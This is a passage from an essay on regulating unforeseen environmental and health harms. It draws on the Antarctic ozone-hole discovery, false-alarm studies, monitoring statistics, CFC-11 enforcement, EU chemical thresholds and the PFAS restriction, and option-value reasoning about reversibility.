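The answer also depends on what "worst" means. If it means deaths so far, neglect probably caused more than ignorance did. The World Health Organization attributes more than 200,000 deaths a year to asbestos at work, most of them from lung cancer and a minority from mesothelioma, the disease that was unimagined until 1959. If it means money, Fukushima ranks very high, since the Japanese government estimated in 2016 that it would cost 21.5 trillion yen. If it means geographical reach, or how bad things could have become, CFCs are the strongest candidate, because they thinned the ozone layer, which protects the whole planet. CFCs are also the best case for Stirling's side, because a substance that nobody suspects can spread everywhere before it meets the resistance that a known poison usually does.

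### The search for false alarms

Critics of precaution say that regulators who heed every warning will mostly restrict harmless things. The editors of the first volume invited industry representatives to send examples but received none they thought suitable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, then searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 alleged false alarms. Hansen and Tickner described the results again for the second volume.

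They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if a regulator had acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the risk wasn't real. On the scale they borrowed from climate scientists, high confidence starts at 67%. They looked for evidence first from international scientific panels, then from national agencies, and turned to individual papers only if neither had reviewed the question.

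| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The United States required a cancer warning on saccharin from 1977 because it caused bladder tumours in rats, but scientists now think the mechanism doesn't apply to people. The other three genuine false alarms were restrictions on irradiated food, a 1971 decision to plant extra maize against a crop disease that never returned on a large scale, and the American swine flu campaign of 1976.

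The swine flu campaign shows that precaution can cause unexpected harm. After a new strain infected 12 soldiers and one died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials suspended the programme over a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December they had reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The disease struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. One member of the advisory committee had given good advice without naming the disease. He had suggested stockpiling the vaccine until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, because he was wary of putting foreign material into nearly 200 million bodies.

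Four out of 88 is under 5%, but the share would rise to 41% if all 32 unsettled cases turned out to be harmless. The rules also make it hard for a case to count as false. They exclude alarms that frightened the public without leading to regulation, such as the MMR scare, which reduced vaccination in Britain. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and some of their verdicts do look odd. They list monosodium glutamate, a common flavouring, as a real risk and BSE as unsettled.

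The American risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox criticized the "real risk" verdicts in 2007, objecting that the researchers had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. By such criteria, he argued, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. The criticism is serious because such an error would hide the false alarms the researchers were looking for. But it doesn't support the opposite claim that precaution is mostly wasted. The critics who supplied the 88 examples had every reason to pick strong examples of false alarms, yet many of the risks they chose, including acid rain and ozone depletion, were real.

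None of this tests precaution against unnamed harms, because regulators can raise a false alarm only about a harm that somebody has named. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a hostile review of the first volume, accepted that the harm from CFCs was a complete surprise but questioned whether governments should guard against perils that nobody has reason to suspect. It pointed out that almost every invention has had unforeseen consequences, and that many, such as the later uses of aspirin, were good. This is a strong argument against banning things because of ignorance alone, but a much weaker one against cheap preparations that would help with whatever went wrong.

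### A claim the evidence supports, and a fairer test

The record supports only the narrower claim that some of the most widespread harms began in societal ignorance, when even a careful estimate of the listed harms could not have included them. But much of the damage in the late-lessons cases came after somebody had named the harm, and the best-documented accidents came from listed events that managers had dismissed as too unlikely. A regulator who prepared only for surprises would have missed most of the entries in the right-hand column.

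A better test would start with products instead of disasters. Nicholas Downing and colleagues did something similar for medicines in 2017. They followed all 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the US Food and Drug Administration approved between 2001 and 2010, and found that 71 later had a serious safety problem, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning or a safety alert from the agency. Researchers could go back to each approval file and check whether the assessors had listed the harm, what probability they had given it, and whether anyone outside the agency already knew of it. They would have to decide beforehand how closely a listed harm must match the real one, and whether to rank harms by deaths, cost or reach. The people judging the files shouldn't know which drugs later caused trouble. Medicines are easier to follow than industrial chemicals because doctors record who took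 them, so the result might not apply to a gas that leaks from millions of air conditioners.

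## Long-term monitoring as a detector of unexpected harm

Nobody records who is exposed to a leaking gas, so any harm may go unnoticed unless someone is already measuring the right thing. In 2001, the European Environment Agency's editors made long-term monitoring the second of their twelve lessons. They suspected that governments had assumed evidence of harm would emerge by itself, in time to act on it.

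### From a routine count to a warning

Long-term monitoring can help detect harm from the refrigerant even if nobody suspected it when the monitoring began. Suppose anglers on a lake near a city that uses the refrigerant have counted hatching midges every June for twenty years, because trout eat them. The count has always been between 800 and 1,200. One June it is 500, and the next it is 400. The anglers check their trap and ask a club on another lake whether its count has fallen too. If the fall is real, they compare its timing with droughts, new farms and new chemicals to look for a cause. They then take the result to someone who can restrict the cause.

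Any of these steps can fail. If the anglers had started counting after the gas came into use, they would have thought 400 was normal. If the count had always swung between 100 and 2,000, a count of 400 would not have been evidence of a change. If they had bought a new trap that year, they might have blamed the trap. If several things had changed around the lake at once, they might never have found the cause, and even if they had, they might have had nobody to tell. Scientists ran into most of these problems in the years before they recognised the ozone hole.

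### The record at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey began measuring ozone at Halley Bay in 1956 to improve weather forecasts and test theories of atmospheric circulation. Its observers needed sunlight because they used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which measures the ozone overhead from the ultraviolet light that gets through. According to NERC's *Provisional monthly mean ozone values for Halley between 1956 and 1985*, the observing season runs from the end of August to mid-April, and the readings are most accurate from 6 September. October, when the ozone loss turned out to be greatest, falls within this period.

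Jonathan Shanklin joined the survey in 1977 to work through a backlog of handwritten readings. By chance, the backlog covered the years when ozone began to fall. For an open day in 1983, he wanted to reassure visitors about spray cans and Concorde by showing that ozone was the same as decades earlier, but he recalls in UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole* that it had changed. Spring readings vary a lot with the weather, so he plotted the lowest 11-day average of each spring, which made the decline clear. Nearly all the fall in the October level, from about 300 Dobson units to below 200, had come since 1975.

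Scientists had no reason, based on the forecasts, to look for ozone loss in the Antarctic spring. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*, recall that scientists expected total ozone to fall by about 1% a decade and thought natural variation would hide this for ten years or more. They expected the first effect to appear about 40 km up, where ozone varies little. Within the British survey, earlier work had suggested looking in late January, when Antarctic ozone was steadiest. A programme designed around these expectations could have measured in the wrong month or at the wrong height. Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin (1985), in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*, complained that people often accepted results from models of latitude 30° north "by default as global estimates".

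The British team had good reasons to trust its readings. EBSCO's *Researchers Discover a Hole in the Ozone Layer* notes that a second station, a thousand miles away, had also recorded a spring decline. Joe Farman later said that winds and temperatures over Halley had not shifted during the five years of steepest loss, which counted against the idea that air currents had brought in air with less ozone. The record also covered more than one solar cycle, so the sun was an unlikely cause.

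The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi measured about 200 units on many days in the spring of 1982 at Syowa, another Antarctic station, and reported this at a conference in 1984. But Syowa's record was patchy, so he couldn't show a long decline. A reader commented on RealClimate that people at the conference told him to check his instrument's calibration. According to NOAA, the full significance of his data became clear only after the British paper.

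In the early 1980s, the British Antarctic Survey was looking for savings and considered stopping its ozone measurements at Halley because nothing seemed to be changing.

### What happened to the satellite data

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been mapping ozone since 1978, so people asked why NASA hadn't found the hole first. Wynne gave the usual answer in 2019, which is that NASA had programmed its computers to treat such large changes as false data, and so missed the hole and at first denied the British findings. The late-lessons editors were more cautious in 2001, writing that the satellite programme had detected major depletion but that the results "were considered suspect and set aside".

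The NASA scientists dispute that anyone threw the data out. In a letter reproduced in Pukelsheim's *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), Richard McPeters explained that the software flagged readings below 180 units as possible errors but kept them. Bhartia and McPeters add that the software compared each reading with 21 standard atmospheric profiles, whose ozone totals ran from 200 to 650 units. It couldn't reliably process readings far outside that range.

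In mid-1984, the satellite team processed the ozone readings from October 1983 and saw a sudden increase in flagged values over Antarctica. After ruling out a faulty instrument, the team compared the readings with those from the ground station at the South Pole, which showed a normal 300 Dobson units, but the station's figures were wrong because its operators had used the wrong wavelengths. Halley's figures would have resolved the discrepancy, but the British survey didn't send them to the international archive. In October 1984 the team received new South Pole data that agreed with the satellite, and in December it submitted a summary for a conference the following August. The British paper came out in May, before the conference took place.

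By this account, 22 months passed between the measurements and NASA's presentation:

| Period | Months | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 to June 1984 | 8 | Slow computers and no digital links for moving data |
| June to October 1984 | 4 | Wrong readings from the South Pole |
| October to December 1984 | 2 | Preparing the summary |
| December 1984 to August 1985 | 8 | Waiting for the conference |

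Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team, but the team submitted the conference summary five months before the British paper appeared, which is strong evidence for their account. They also say that staff noticed the problem within hours of processing the data. Farman disagreed and claimed that the software flagged about 70% of that October's data and nobody was told, although he accepted that NASA hadn't deleted anything. Wynne's version is wrong about the filter, because the flags drew the team's attention. His claim that NASA denied the British findings is also hard to reconcile with NASA's August 1985 presentation, which confirmed them. The editors' wording is fair if "set aside" means several months of checking.

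An earlier episode gives the critics some support. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies recalls plotting in the winter of 1978 where the ozone software had failed. The failures, which included readings below about 200 units, were mostly over the Antarctic. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour without resolving the matter. This is one man's memory, and the low readings may have had another cause, since the decline at Halley had barely begun. But it suggests that scientists had an unexplained pattern where the ozone hole was later found and didn't pursue it.

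On 10 October 1983 Shanklin also wrote to NASA's Wallops centre to ask whether satellites confirmed Halley's readings of around 200 units. An official replied that he had forwarded the letter to a colleague, but there is no record that anyone passed it to the Goddard centre, which handled the satellite data. Goddard hadn't yet processed that month's readings. If the letter had been on file there in June 1984, the team would have had a sound ground measurement to compare with the faulty one. This was institutional ignorance, since each group had data the other needed.

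UKRI cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that the Montreal Protocol would have come five to ten years later if three British scientists hadn't found the Antarctic ozone hole when they did. That seems much too long, because NASA was due to present the same finding three months after their paper. A delay that long would be more believable if nobody had been measuring ozone there at all.

### How many cases it takes

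Antarctic ozone fell by a third, which is easy to see in a good record. Most increases in disease are much harder to detect. Suppose an illness strikes one person in 100,000 each year, and a chemical doubles that rate. A health agency wants an 80% chance of detecting the doubling (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the rate has not changed.

Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. The square root of such a count has a standard deviation of about one half, whatever the average count. If the chemical multiplies the rate by R, the number of cases the agency needs to expect without the chemical is roughly

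(1.24 ÷ (√R − 1))².

The 1.24 is half the sum of 1.64 and 0.84, the numbers of standard deviations that correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power. For a doubling, the formula gives (1.24 ÷ 0.414)², or about nine cases. At one case per 100,000 people a year, nine cases correspond to 900,000 person-years, such as 100,000 people followed for nine years.

With nine cases expected, the agency should raise the alarm at 15. If nothing is wrong, it still has a 4% chance of seeing 15 or more, a false positive. If the rate has doubled, it expects 18 cases and has a 79% chance of seeing at least 15. The other 21% of the time it misses a real harm, a false negative.

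A town of 100,000 people followed for one year would expect only one case. Keeping false alarms below 5% means counting only four or more cases as a significant increase. If the chemical had doubled the disease rate, the town would reach that threshold only 14% of the time, so the study would usually find "no significant increase." The European Environment Agency's *Science for precautionary decision‑making* warns that people can misinterpret science and put off action as a result, and treating a study this small as proof of safety is an easy way to do so. Detecting a smaller increase of 20% would require about 170 expected cases, or 17 million person-years.

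Watching many diseases at once produces false alarms. Suppose the agency tracks 1,000 combinations of disease and district, each with nine expected cases, and the true rate has doubled in ten of them. The table shows what the agency can expect at two alarm levels.

| Alarm level | False alarms | Real doublings found | Real doublings missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cases | 41 | 8 | 2 |
| 20 cases | 1 | 3 or 4 | 6 or 7 |

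At the lower level, about five out of six alarms are false, but the agency finds most of the real harms. This trade-off is worthwhile if an alarm leads only to a closer look at medical records, but not if it leads straight to a ban. The agency can reduce both false alarms and missed harms only by collecting more data or by watching diseases with a very low background rate, such as the cancer that revealed the harm from DES.

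### A banned gas returns

Monitoring can also reveal that people aren't doing what everyone assumed. The Montreal Protocol required countries to end production of CFC-11, one of the two main CFCs, by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that the decline in the concentration of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, although countries were reporting almost no production. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the new emissions came from the north. Other pollutants in the air reaching Mauna Loa, in Hawaii, pointed to eastern Asia.

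Campaigners at the Environmental Investigation Agency reported that year that Chinese companies were using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China took action against illegal producers, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

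The CFC-11 case is the best evidence that the whole sequence, from baseline to enforcement, can work. But scientists already knew what CFC-11 does to ozone, and a treaty already banned it. Someone who finds an unexplained rise in an unfamiliar chemical has no such treaty to appeal to. Even with CFC-11, about six years passed between the change and the first report, and too few stations were near other possible sources to locate the rest of the emissions.

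### Looking for chemicals that aren't on a list

An ordinary laboratory test of river water finds only the chemicals the laboratory has chosen to look for. Chemists now also use non-target screening, in which a high-resolution mass spectrometer measures the masses of molecules so precisely that they can often work out the molecules' formulas. The chemists record every signal, often thousands per sample, and compare them with databases and earlier samples. If a signal suddenly grows stronger, they can investigate it before they know which chemical is causing it.

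Scientists at a monitoring station on the Rhine near Basel screen the water every day for chemicals that routine tests would miss. Juliane Hollender and colleagues reported in 2017 that this screening had revealed ten large spills in 2014, totalling more than 25 tonnes of such chemicals. Chemists can also search the stored signals years later if someone begins to suspect a particular compound.

The method shows that a chemical is present, but not that it does harm. It works better when biologists have noticed something wrong. For decades, coho salmon had been dying in streams around Seattle after rain. Zhenyu Tian and colleagues took water containing chemicals from tyre rubber, repeatedly separated the mixture and tested the parts on fish to find which of some 2,000 initial chemical signals mattered. In December 2020 they reported that 6PPD-quinone, which forms when a common tyre preservative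 reacts with ozone, had killed the salmon.

Chemists cannot identify most of the signals they record, and no single instrument detects everything. Standard equipment often misses very small molecules that dissolve easily in water, and these could well include the acid from the refrigerant.

### Paying for records with no end date

The best-known long record is the Keeling Curve of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa. Charles David Keeling installed his equipment on the remote volcano in 1957 because carbon dioxide levels elsewhere seemed to vary too much from place to place to represent the whole globe (Viste, 2026, *Counting his years in CO2*). The level has risen from about 315 parts per million in 1958 to a monthly average of 431 in April 2026. The Scripps Institution of Oceanography and NOAA both measure it there, with separate instruments and procedures (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *Atmospheric carbon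 dioxide hits record 431 ppm*). The NASA team lacked a reliable second measurement like this in 1984.

Since 2025, the US government has repeatedly tried to end NOAA's part in this work. Eos reported that the government's budget proposal of 30 June 2025, for the 2026 fiscal year, contained no money for climate research. A list from Senator Cantwell's office (2025) shows that the proposal would have eliminated the Global Monitoring Laboratory, including its sites at Mauna Loa and the South Pole. Revkin writes in *Sustaining Long-Term Science in a Short-Term World* that Congress reduced the cuts, but that the budget for maintaining the Keeling Curve has been declining.

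In April 2026 a pause in federal grants led to furloughs at the laboratory. Staff returned after the government released the money, which CU Boulder's *University statement on NOAA GML funding* (2026) puts at $4.28 million. By then the administration had proposed a 2027 budget that would again end funding for the monitoring network and Mauna Loa, according to Inside Climate News' *NOAA Defends Cuts to Research and Climate Monitoring at Budget Hearing*. The House Science Committee (2026) notes that the same proposal would cut sustained ocean observations by 79%, to about $11 million.

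Long records were hard to fund even before this administration. The physicist Will Happer, who thinks more carbon dioxide would be good for the world but supports continued measurement, told Revkin in 2017 that legislators ask scientists "Aren't you finished yet?" The question is reasonable, since a government can't measure everything forever and most records will never reveal a disaster. But a gap in a record can't be filled later. If the British survey had closed its ozone programme in 1980, nobody could have recovered the ozone measurements over Halley for October 1982. A sensible compromise is to protect records that are already long, cover large areas and serve several purposes, and to judge new ones more strictly.

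A government may also fail to act on a good record. KPBS's *How San Diego climate research shaped a landmark greenhouse gas ruling* (2026) describes how the Keeling Curve helped lead to the US finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the basis for regulating them. The government dropped that finding in February 2026, while the measured level of carbon dioxide was still rising.

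### Missing instruments and slow harms

Scientists can't monitor a substance that their instruments can't detect, and they once couldn't detect TBT at the concentrations that harm snails. One remedy is to store samples and test them when better instruments exist. Australian scientists have been filling tanks with clean air at Cape Grim, in Tasmania, since 1978. In 2014 Johannes Laube and colleagues used this air, along with old air trapped in Greenland's snow, to find four previously undetected ozone-depleting gases and work out when they had begun to build up. But scientists still have to decide what to store, and a later study may need something they didn't keep. Frozen lake water, for example, can't be used to count the lake's midges.

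Slow harms are a more serious problem. If an illness takes thirty years to develop, even a perfect health register will show nothing until thirty years after sales begin. If the regulator bans the product as soon as the first cases appear, people exposed just before the ban could still fall ill thirty years later. She can get an earlier signal by measuring the chemical in water, wildlife or people's blood. For the refrigerant, samples from the lakes would show within a few years whether the acid was accumulating. She would still have to decide what the results meant. Lovelock measured CFCs accurately but saw no hazard in them.

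## Judging persistence and reversibility before the harm is known

Lovelock's figures showed that CFCs had spread through both hemispheres and that almost nothing was removing them. This was a warning, though not about ozone, that any harm CFCs did would be widespread and last for decades. In 2001 the European Environment Agency's editors proposed that regulators look for warnings of this kind, because they thought a regulator could allow for how hard an action would be to undo even without knowing what harm it might do.

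### Properties that limit a surprise

The editors gave CFCs and related gases, PCBs, and the petrol additive MTBE as examples. All were new, artificial and easily dispersed, and the editors thought people had known enough about their persistence from the outset to treat it as a warning. They also mentioned build-up in living things and the scale of use. Persistence determines how long exposure continues after people stop releasing a substance, spread determines where it happens, and build-up affects how much ends up in an animal's tissues. A novel substance has no history of exposure to learn from, and one used worldwide leaves no unexposed place for comparison.

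A regulator can easily calculate the effect of persistence before anyone knows what a chemical does. Suppose factories release one tonne a year of a chemical with a half-life of 60 days. The amount in the environment levels off at about 0.24 tonnes, which is the yearly release times the half-life in years, divided by 0.693. If someone then discovers a harm and the factories stop, 90% of the chemical disappears within seven months. With a half-life of 100 years, the amount keeps growing towards 144 tonnes, and 90% of whatever is there when the factories stop takes 332 years to disappear.

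The calculation can set a bound on exposure but not on injury, so a short half-life is somewhat reassuring but doesn't prove safety. DES soon left a woman's body when she stopped taking it, yet her daughter could develop cancer twenty years later. Antibiotic resistance, which the editors also listed as long-lasting, has no half-life because bacteria reproduce.

The editors also suggested treating one known harm as a reason to suspect others, because the quick, obvious effects of sulphur dioxide, radiation, benzene, asbestos, TBT and PCBs appeared before the slow ones, sometimes by decades. The absence of quick effects is no reassurance, since neither CFCs nor BSE produced any before their slower harms appeared.

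### Thresholds in European chemicals law

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, sets numerical limits for persistence and build-up. In 2023 the EU added mobility, or how easily a chemical travels with water, to its labelling rules. The ordinary half-life limits and the first mobility limit below appear in guidance by UL (2023), a product-testing company.

| Measure | Ordinary limit | "Very" limit |
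|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | over 60 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | over 40 days | over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | over 180 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | over 120 days | over 180 days |
| Build-up (bioconcentration factor) | over 2,000 | over 5,000 |
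| Mobility (log Koc) | below 3 | below 2 |

A chemical meets the persistence criterion if it exceeds any one of the half-life limits. The bioconcentration factor is a chemical's concentration in fish divided by its concentration in the surrounding water. At a factor of 5,000, fish in water containing 1 microgram per litre would contain 5 milligrams per kilogram. Koc measures how strongly a chemical binds to organic matter in soil, and a chemical with a low value washes into groundwater easily.

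A chemical that exceeds only the ordinary limits for persistence and bioaccumulation must also be toxic to qualify for special control. One test of toxicity, which Umweltbundesamt's *The final PMT/vPvM criteria after public consultation* repeats from REACH, is a long-term no-effect concentration for aquatic life below 0.01 milligrams per litre. But a chemical that is both very persistent and very bioaccumulative qualifies without evidence of toxicity. The EU can list it as a substance of very high concern and then prohibit any use it hasn't authorised. This goes further than the Commission's 2000 communication, which required someone to identify a dangerous effect first.

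The labelling rules treat very mobile chemicals in a similar way. According to HSA's *New hazard classes 2023*, the label for a very persistent, very mobile chemical reads "Can cause very long-lasting and diffuse contamination of water resources", with no mention of injury to anyone. The acid from the hypothetical refrigerant would probably need this label, since it lasts for centuries and washes into lakes. If the acid didn't build up in fish, it would have met neither of the older definitions.

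The limits are less exact than they look. Chemicals break down more slowly in the cold, so assessors commonly multiply a half-life measured at 20 °C by about 2.1 to estimate it at 12 °C. A laboratory result of 25 days in fresh water then becomes 53 days, which is over the limit. Assessors also have to reconcile studies that disagree, and REACH Online's *Annex XIII* requires them to weigh all the evidence using expert judgement. Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, had proposed a mobility limit of 4 instead of 3, which would have included chemicals that bind to soil up to ten times more strongly.

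The six unimagined harms in the late-lessons cases provide a rough test of the older rules on persistence and build-up. The rules would have caught two of the six, PCBs and TBT, though they might have missed TBT at first. PCBs clearly meet the criteria. The EU has listed one TBT compound as persistent, accumulating and toxic, but people initially thought TBT broke down faster than it does. CFCs last long enough to qualify but don't build up much in animals. Asbestos lasts indefinitely, but the rules exclude inorganic substances. DES was a medicine whose danger came from when women took it, and BSE wasn't a chemical. This result is consistent with the editors' claim, which was only that screening would make future surprises smaller.

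### The restriction on PFAS

The EU is now applying this reasoning to its largest group of chemicals yet. PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are more than 10,000 synthetic compounds used in products such as coated pans, waterproof jackets and food packaging. Some break down so slowly that journalists call the whole group "forever chemicals". Scientists suspect PFAS of causing liver damage and kidney and testicular cancer, according to dpa-AFX's *EU-Behörde schlägt neue Regeln für Ewigkeitschemikalien vor* (2026). But the EU's auditors complained in November 2026 that companies hadn't registered most PFAS, so officials know little about their possible dangers.

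In January 2023 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway and Sweden proposed banning nearly all uses of PFAS, but left out a few subgroups that break down completely. National Law Review's *RAC and Draft SEAC Opinions Support REACH PFAS Restriction with Targeted Derogations* (2026) explains that the countries excluded these subgroups because they don't share the main concern, persistence. The European Chemicals Agency's risk committee later put them back, saying the evidence didn't justify the exclusion.

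That committee adopted its final opinion on 2 March 2026. White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward* (2026) summarises its argument that removing PFAS from water, soil and wildlife is extremely difficult and very expensive, if it is possible at all, so concentrations rise for as long as people use them. The committee couldn't identify a reliably safe level of exposure, so it used emissions as a proxy for risk. It favoured a full ban after 18 months, with very few exceptions, such as some protective equipment for workers. Slides from the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA, 2026) confirm that the committee considered existing controls insufficient.

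A second committee, which weighs costs and benefits, adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. It supports a group ban with more exceptions for uses where the costs of a ban to society would exceed the benefits. Greenberg Traurig's *EU-Wide PFAS Restrictions Move Forward Under REACH* (2026) gives the usual transition as 18 months, with exceptions lasting 6.5 or 13.5 years. Eight sectors that the committee didn't assess in detail, including machinery and military uses, would get a temporary exemption. On 1 December the agency still had to send both opinions to the Commission, which then has three months to draft the restriction before member states vote. There is no general ban yet, and Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) reports that legislation is due in early 2027.

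Using emissions as a stand-in for risk lets officials act without knowing what each of 10,000 chemicals does, but it treats every kilogram as equally risky. This is hard to defend for fluoropolymers, the plastics in non-stick coatings. The risk committee found limited evidence that they are mobile, build up in animals or are toxic. It included them mainly because making and disposing of them releases other PFAS. Emission limits on factories might have prevented some of those releases, but the committee said it didn't have the information to set any.

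The restriction also shows that persistence reveals little about how much cost is justified. The second committee measured benefits partly by the emissions a ban would avoid, and said the proposers had chosen exceptions of five and twelve years (on top of the 18 months) rather arbitrarily. ABC Color's *La agencia química de la UE respalda restringir PFAS a escala europea* (2026) adds that the committee lacked the information to judge the costs and benefits of proposed measures. The case for a group ban is still strong where a substitute exists, because the ban stops manufacturers from replacing one PFAS with a similar, untested one.

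### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

A mistake can also be hard to correct because people have built so much around it. Collingridge uses lead in petrol as an example in *The Social Control of Technology*. Refiners began adding it in the 1920s to stop engines knocking, and carmakers then designed engines that needed it. When governments later wanted to remove the lead, cars and refineries had to change as well as the fuel.

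This is Collingridge's dilemma of control. When leaded petrol was new, officials could have stopped its use cheaply, but they had little evidence of what traffic fumes would do to the public. Fifty years later they had the evidence, but stopping had become expensive. Collingridge thought that earlier forecasts of harm, the usual response, would never be good enough, so he tried to keep the later cost of correction low. He wanted decision-makers to prefer options whose faults would show up quickly, do limited damage in the meantime, and be cheap and fast to correct. *The Management of Scale* (1992) lists features that make a technology inflexible, including large units, long construction times, heavy investment and dependence on special infrastructure.

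Suppose manufacturers can build an air conditioner that works only with the new refrigerant, or one that would also accept a substitute and costs €50 more. If governments ban the gas, owners will pay €800 to replace the first model or €100 to refit the second. The flexible model saves €700 if there is a ban, so it is worth the extra €50 if the chance of a ban is above about 7%, regardless of which harm leads to it.

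She still has to estimate that 7%, and her estimate depends on which record she uses. Only three of the 222 medicines in Downing's study, or 1.4%, left the market. Governments have restricted all three earlier generations of fluorinated refrigerants, two because of ozone and one because of global warming. The refrigerant record is much closer to the case, and it makes the €50 look cheap.

People don't always correct a mistake when they can. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* notes that regulators were slow to act on asbestos dust even though it was known to be permanent.

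### What the ability to stop is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed how to put a value on keeping a decision open. Suppose a new technology pays 10 now. In a later period it will either pay another 20 or cost 40, with equal probability, and everyone will learn which before that period begins.

| Choice | Now | Later, if good | Later, if bad | Expected total |
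|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy with no way back | 10 | 20 | −40 | 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 |
| Wait, then deploy if the news is good | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 + 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Deploy, then withdraw if the news is bad | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 + 10 + 0 = 20 |

An analyst who overlooked the information due later would be indifferent between irreversible deployment and never deploying, since each is worth 0. Waiting is worth 10 because the regulator can use what she learns. Reversible deployment is better still, because she also gets the immediate benefit of 10.

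In practice withdrawal costs something. If it costs 12, the value of the last option falls to 20 − 0.5 × 12 = 14. The option becomes worse than waiting only if withdrawal costs more than 20. Persistence also lowers the option's value. If a quarter of the harm would continue after withdrawal, the regulator loses 10 in the bad case, and the option is worth 15. If more than half would continue, she should wait. This is why a regulator can be more relaxed about a gas that disappears in weeks than about one that stays for centuries, even if both are equally easy to take off the market.

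Waiting is useful only if the regulator learns something in the meantime. Some harms appear only when people use a product, so she learns nothing about them by waiting. She can instead permit a small release, such as 1% of the planned use. She then gains 0.1 now and risks 0.4 later, so the expected total is 0.1 + 10 − 0.2 = 9.9. This is nearly as good as waiting would be if the information arrived without a trial. But a trial this small may miss the harm.

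### When nobody can list the loss

The calculation used a loss of 40 and a probability of one half. Under ignorance, the regulator has neither figure. Call the probability of some unlisted harm p and its size H, and suppose the technology still pays 10 now and 20 later if no harm appears. The expected values are then:

- irreversible deployment: 10 + 20(1 − p) − pH
- waiting: 20(1 − p)
- deployment with complete withdrawal: 10 + 20(1 − p)

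Deployment with complete withdrawal is better than the other two options whatever p and H are. The preference for reversible technology therefore holds even under ignorance, provided that reversibility costs nothing extra and somebody notices the harm in time. The case for waiting is much weaker, because waiting is better than irreversible deployment only if pH is greater than 10, and nobody can calculate pH for a harm that isn't on the list. The regulator also can't say how long to wait, because she doesn't know what information she is waiting for.

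Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005), in *Living with uncertainty*, raise a related objection to the French version of the precautionary principle, which calls for "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage. They ask how anyone can say that unknown damage would be irreversible, or what response would be proportionate to it. They are right about proportion, as the arbitrary periods in the PFAS proposal suggest, but less convincing about irreversibility. A regulator can often tell that a release is irreversible without knowing what damage it will do, for example by measuring the half-life of the acid.

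### What ignorance hides on the other side

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, including doing nothing, because any of them might cause serious harm. A government that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, and one that delays a medicine may leave patients to die. Sunstein thought people found the principle helpful only because they noticed some dangers and overlooked others. They worry most about vivid or recent disasters, and they mind losing what they have more than missing out on a gain.

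Ignorance makes the objection stronger, because a new technology may have benefits that nobody has listed, as aspirin did. If unlisted benefits are as likely and as large as unlisted harms, they cancel out, and the regulator seems to have only the listed outcomes to weigh.

Stirling replies that precaution applies equally to every option, including doing nothing, and is meant to steer innovation between alternatives. This rebuts the charge of bias but doesn't settle which option the regulator should choose. Stirling accepts that no wording of the principle can serve as a complete decision rule.

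Some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A regulator who refuses a persistent chemical this year loses a year of its benefits but can approve it next year, whereas one who approves it can't recover what has been released. Being able to stop matters even when she is equally ignorant about good and bad outcomes. Suppose the unforeseen outcomes are worth +40 or −40 with equal chances. They add nothing on average to an irreversible deployment, but they add 20 to one she can withdraw, because she keeps the gains and avoids the losses. Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle, later endorsed paying something to keep options open when a harm might be irreversible, but he pointed out that money spent on precautions can't be recovered either.

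This reply fails when delay does permanent harm. If the new air conditioners would prevent 200 deaths a year in heatwaves, a five-year delay would result in 1,000 preventable deaths. The reply also assumes that refusals are temporary, but the American cancer warning on saccharin lasted until 2000. Even if a refusal is temporary, a small firm may not survive a few years without sales, and its engineers will find other work.

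The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky raised a different difficulty in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He argued that societies become safer largely by trying things and correcting errors, so a regulator who demands proof of safety before any trial prevents people from learning how to be safe. Collingridge could agree with much of this, since he wanted to make errors easy to correct, not to prevent them all. They disagree about substances that spread everywhere, because these may be impossible to control after the first trial.

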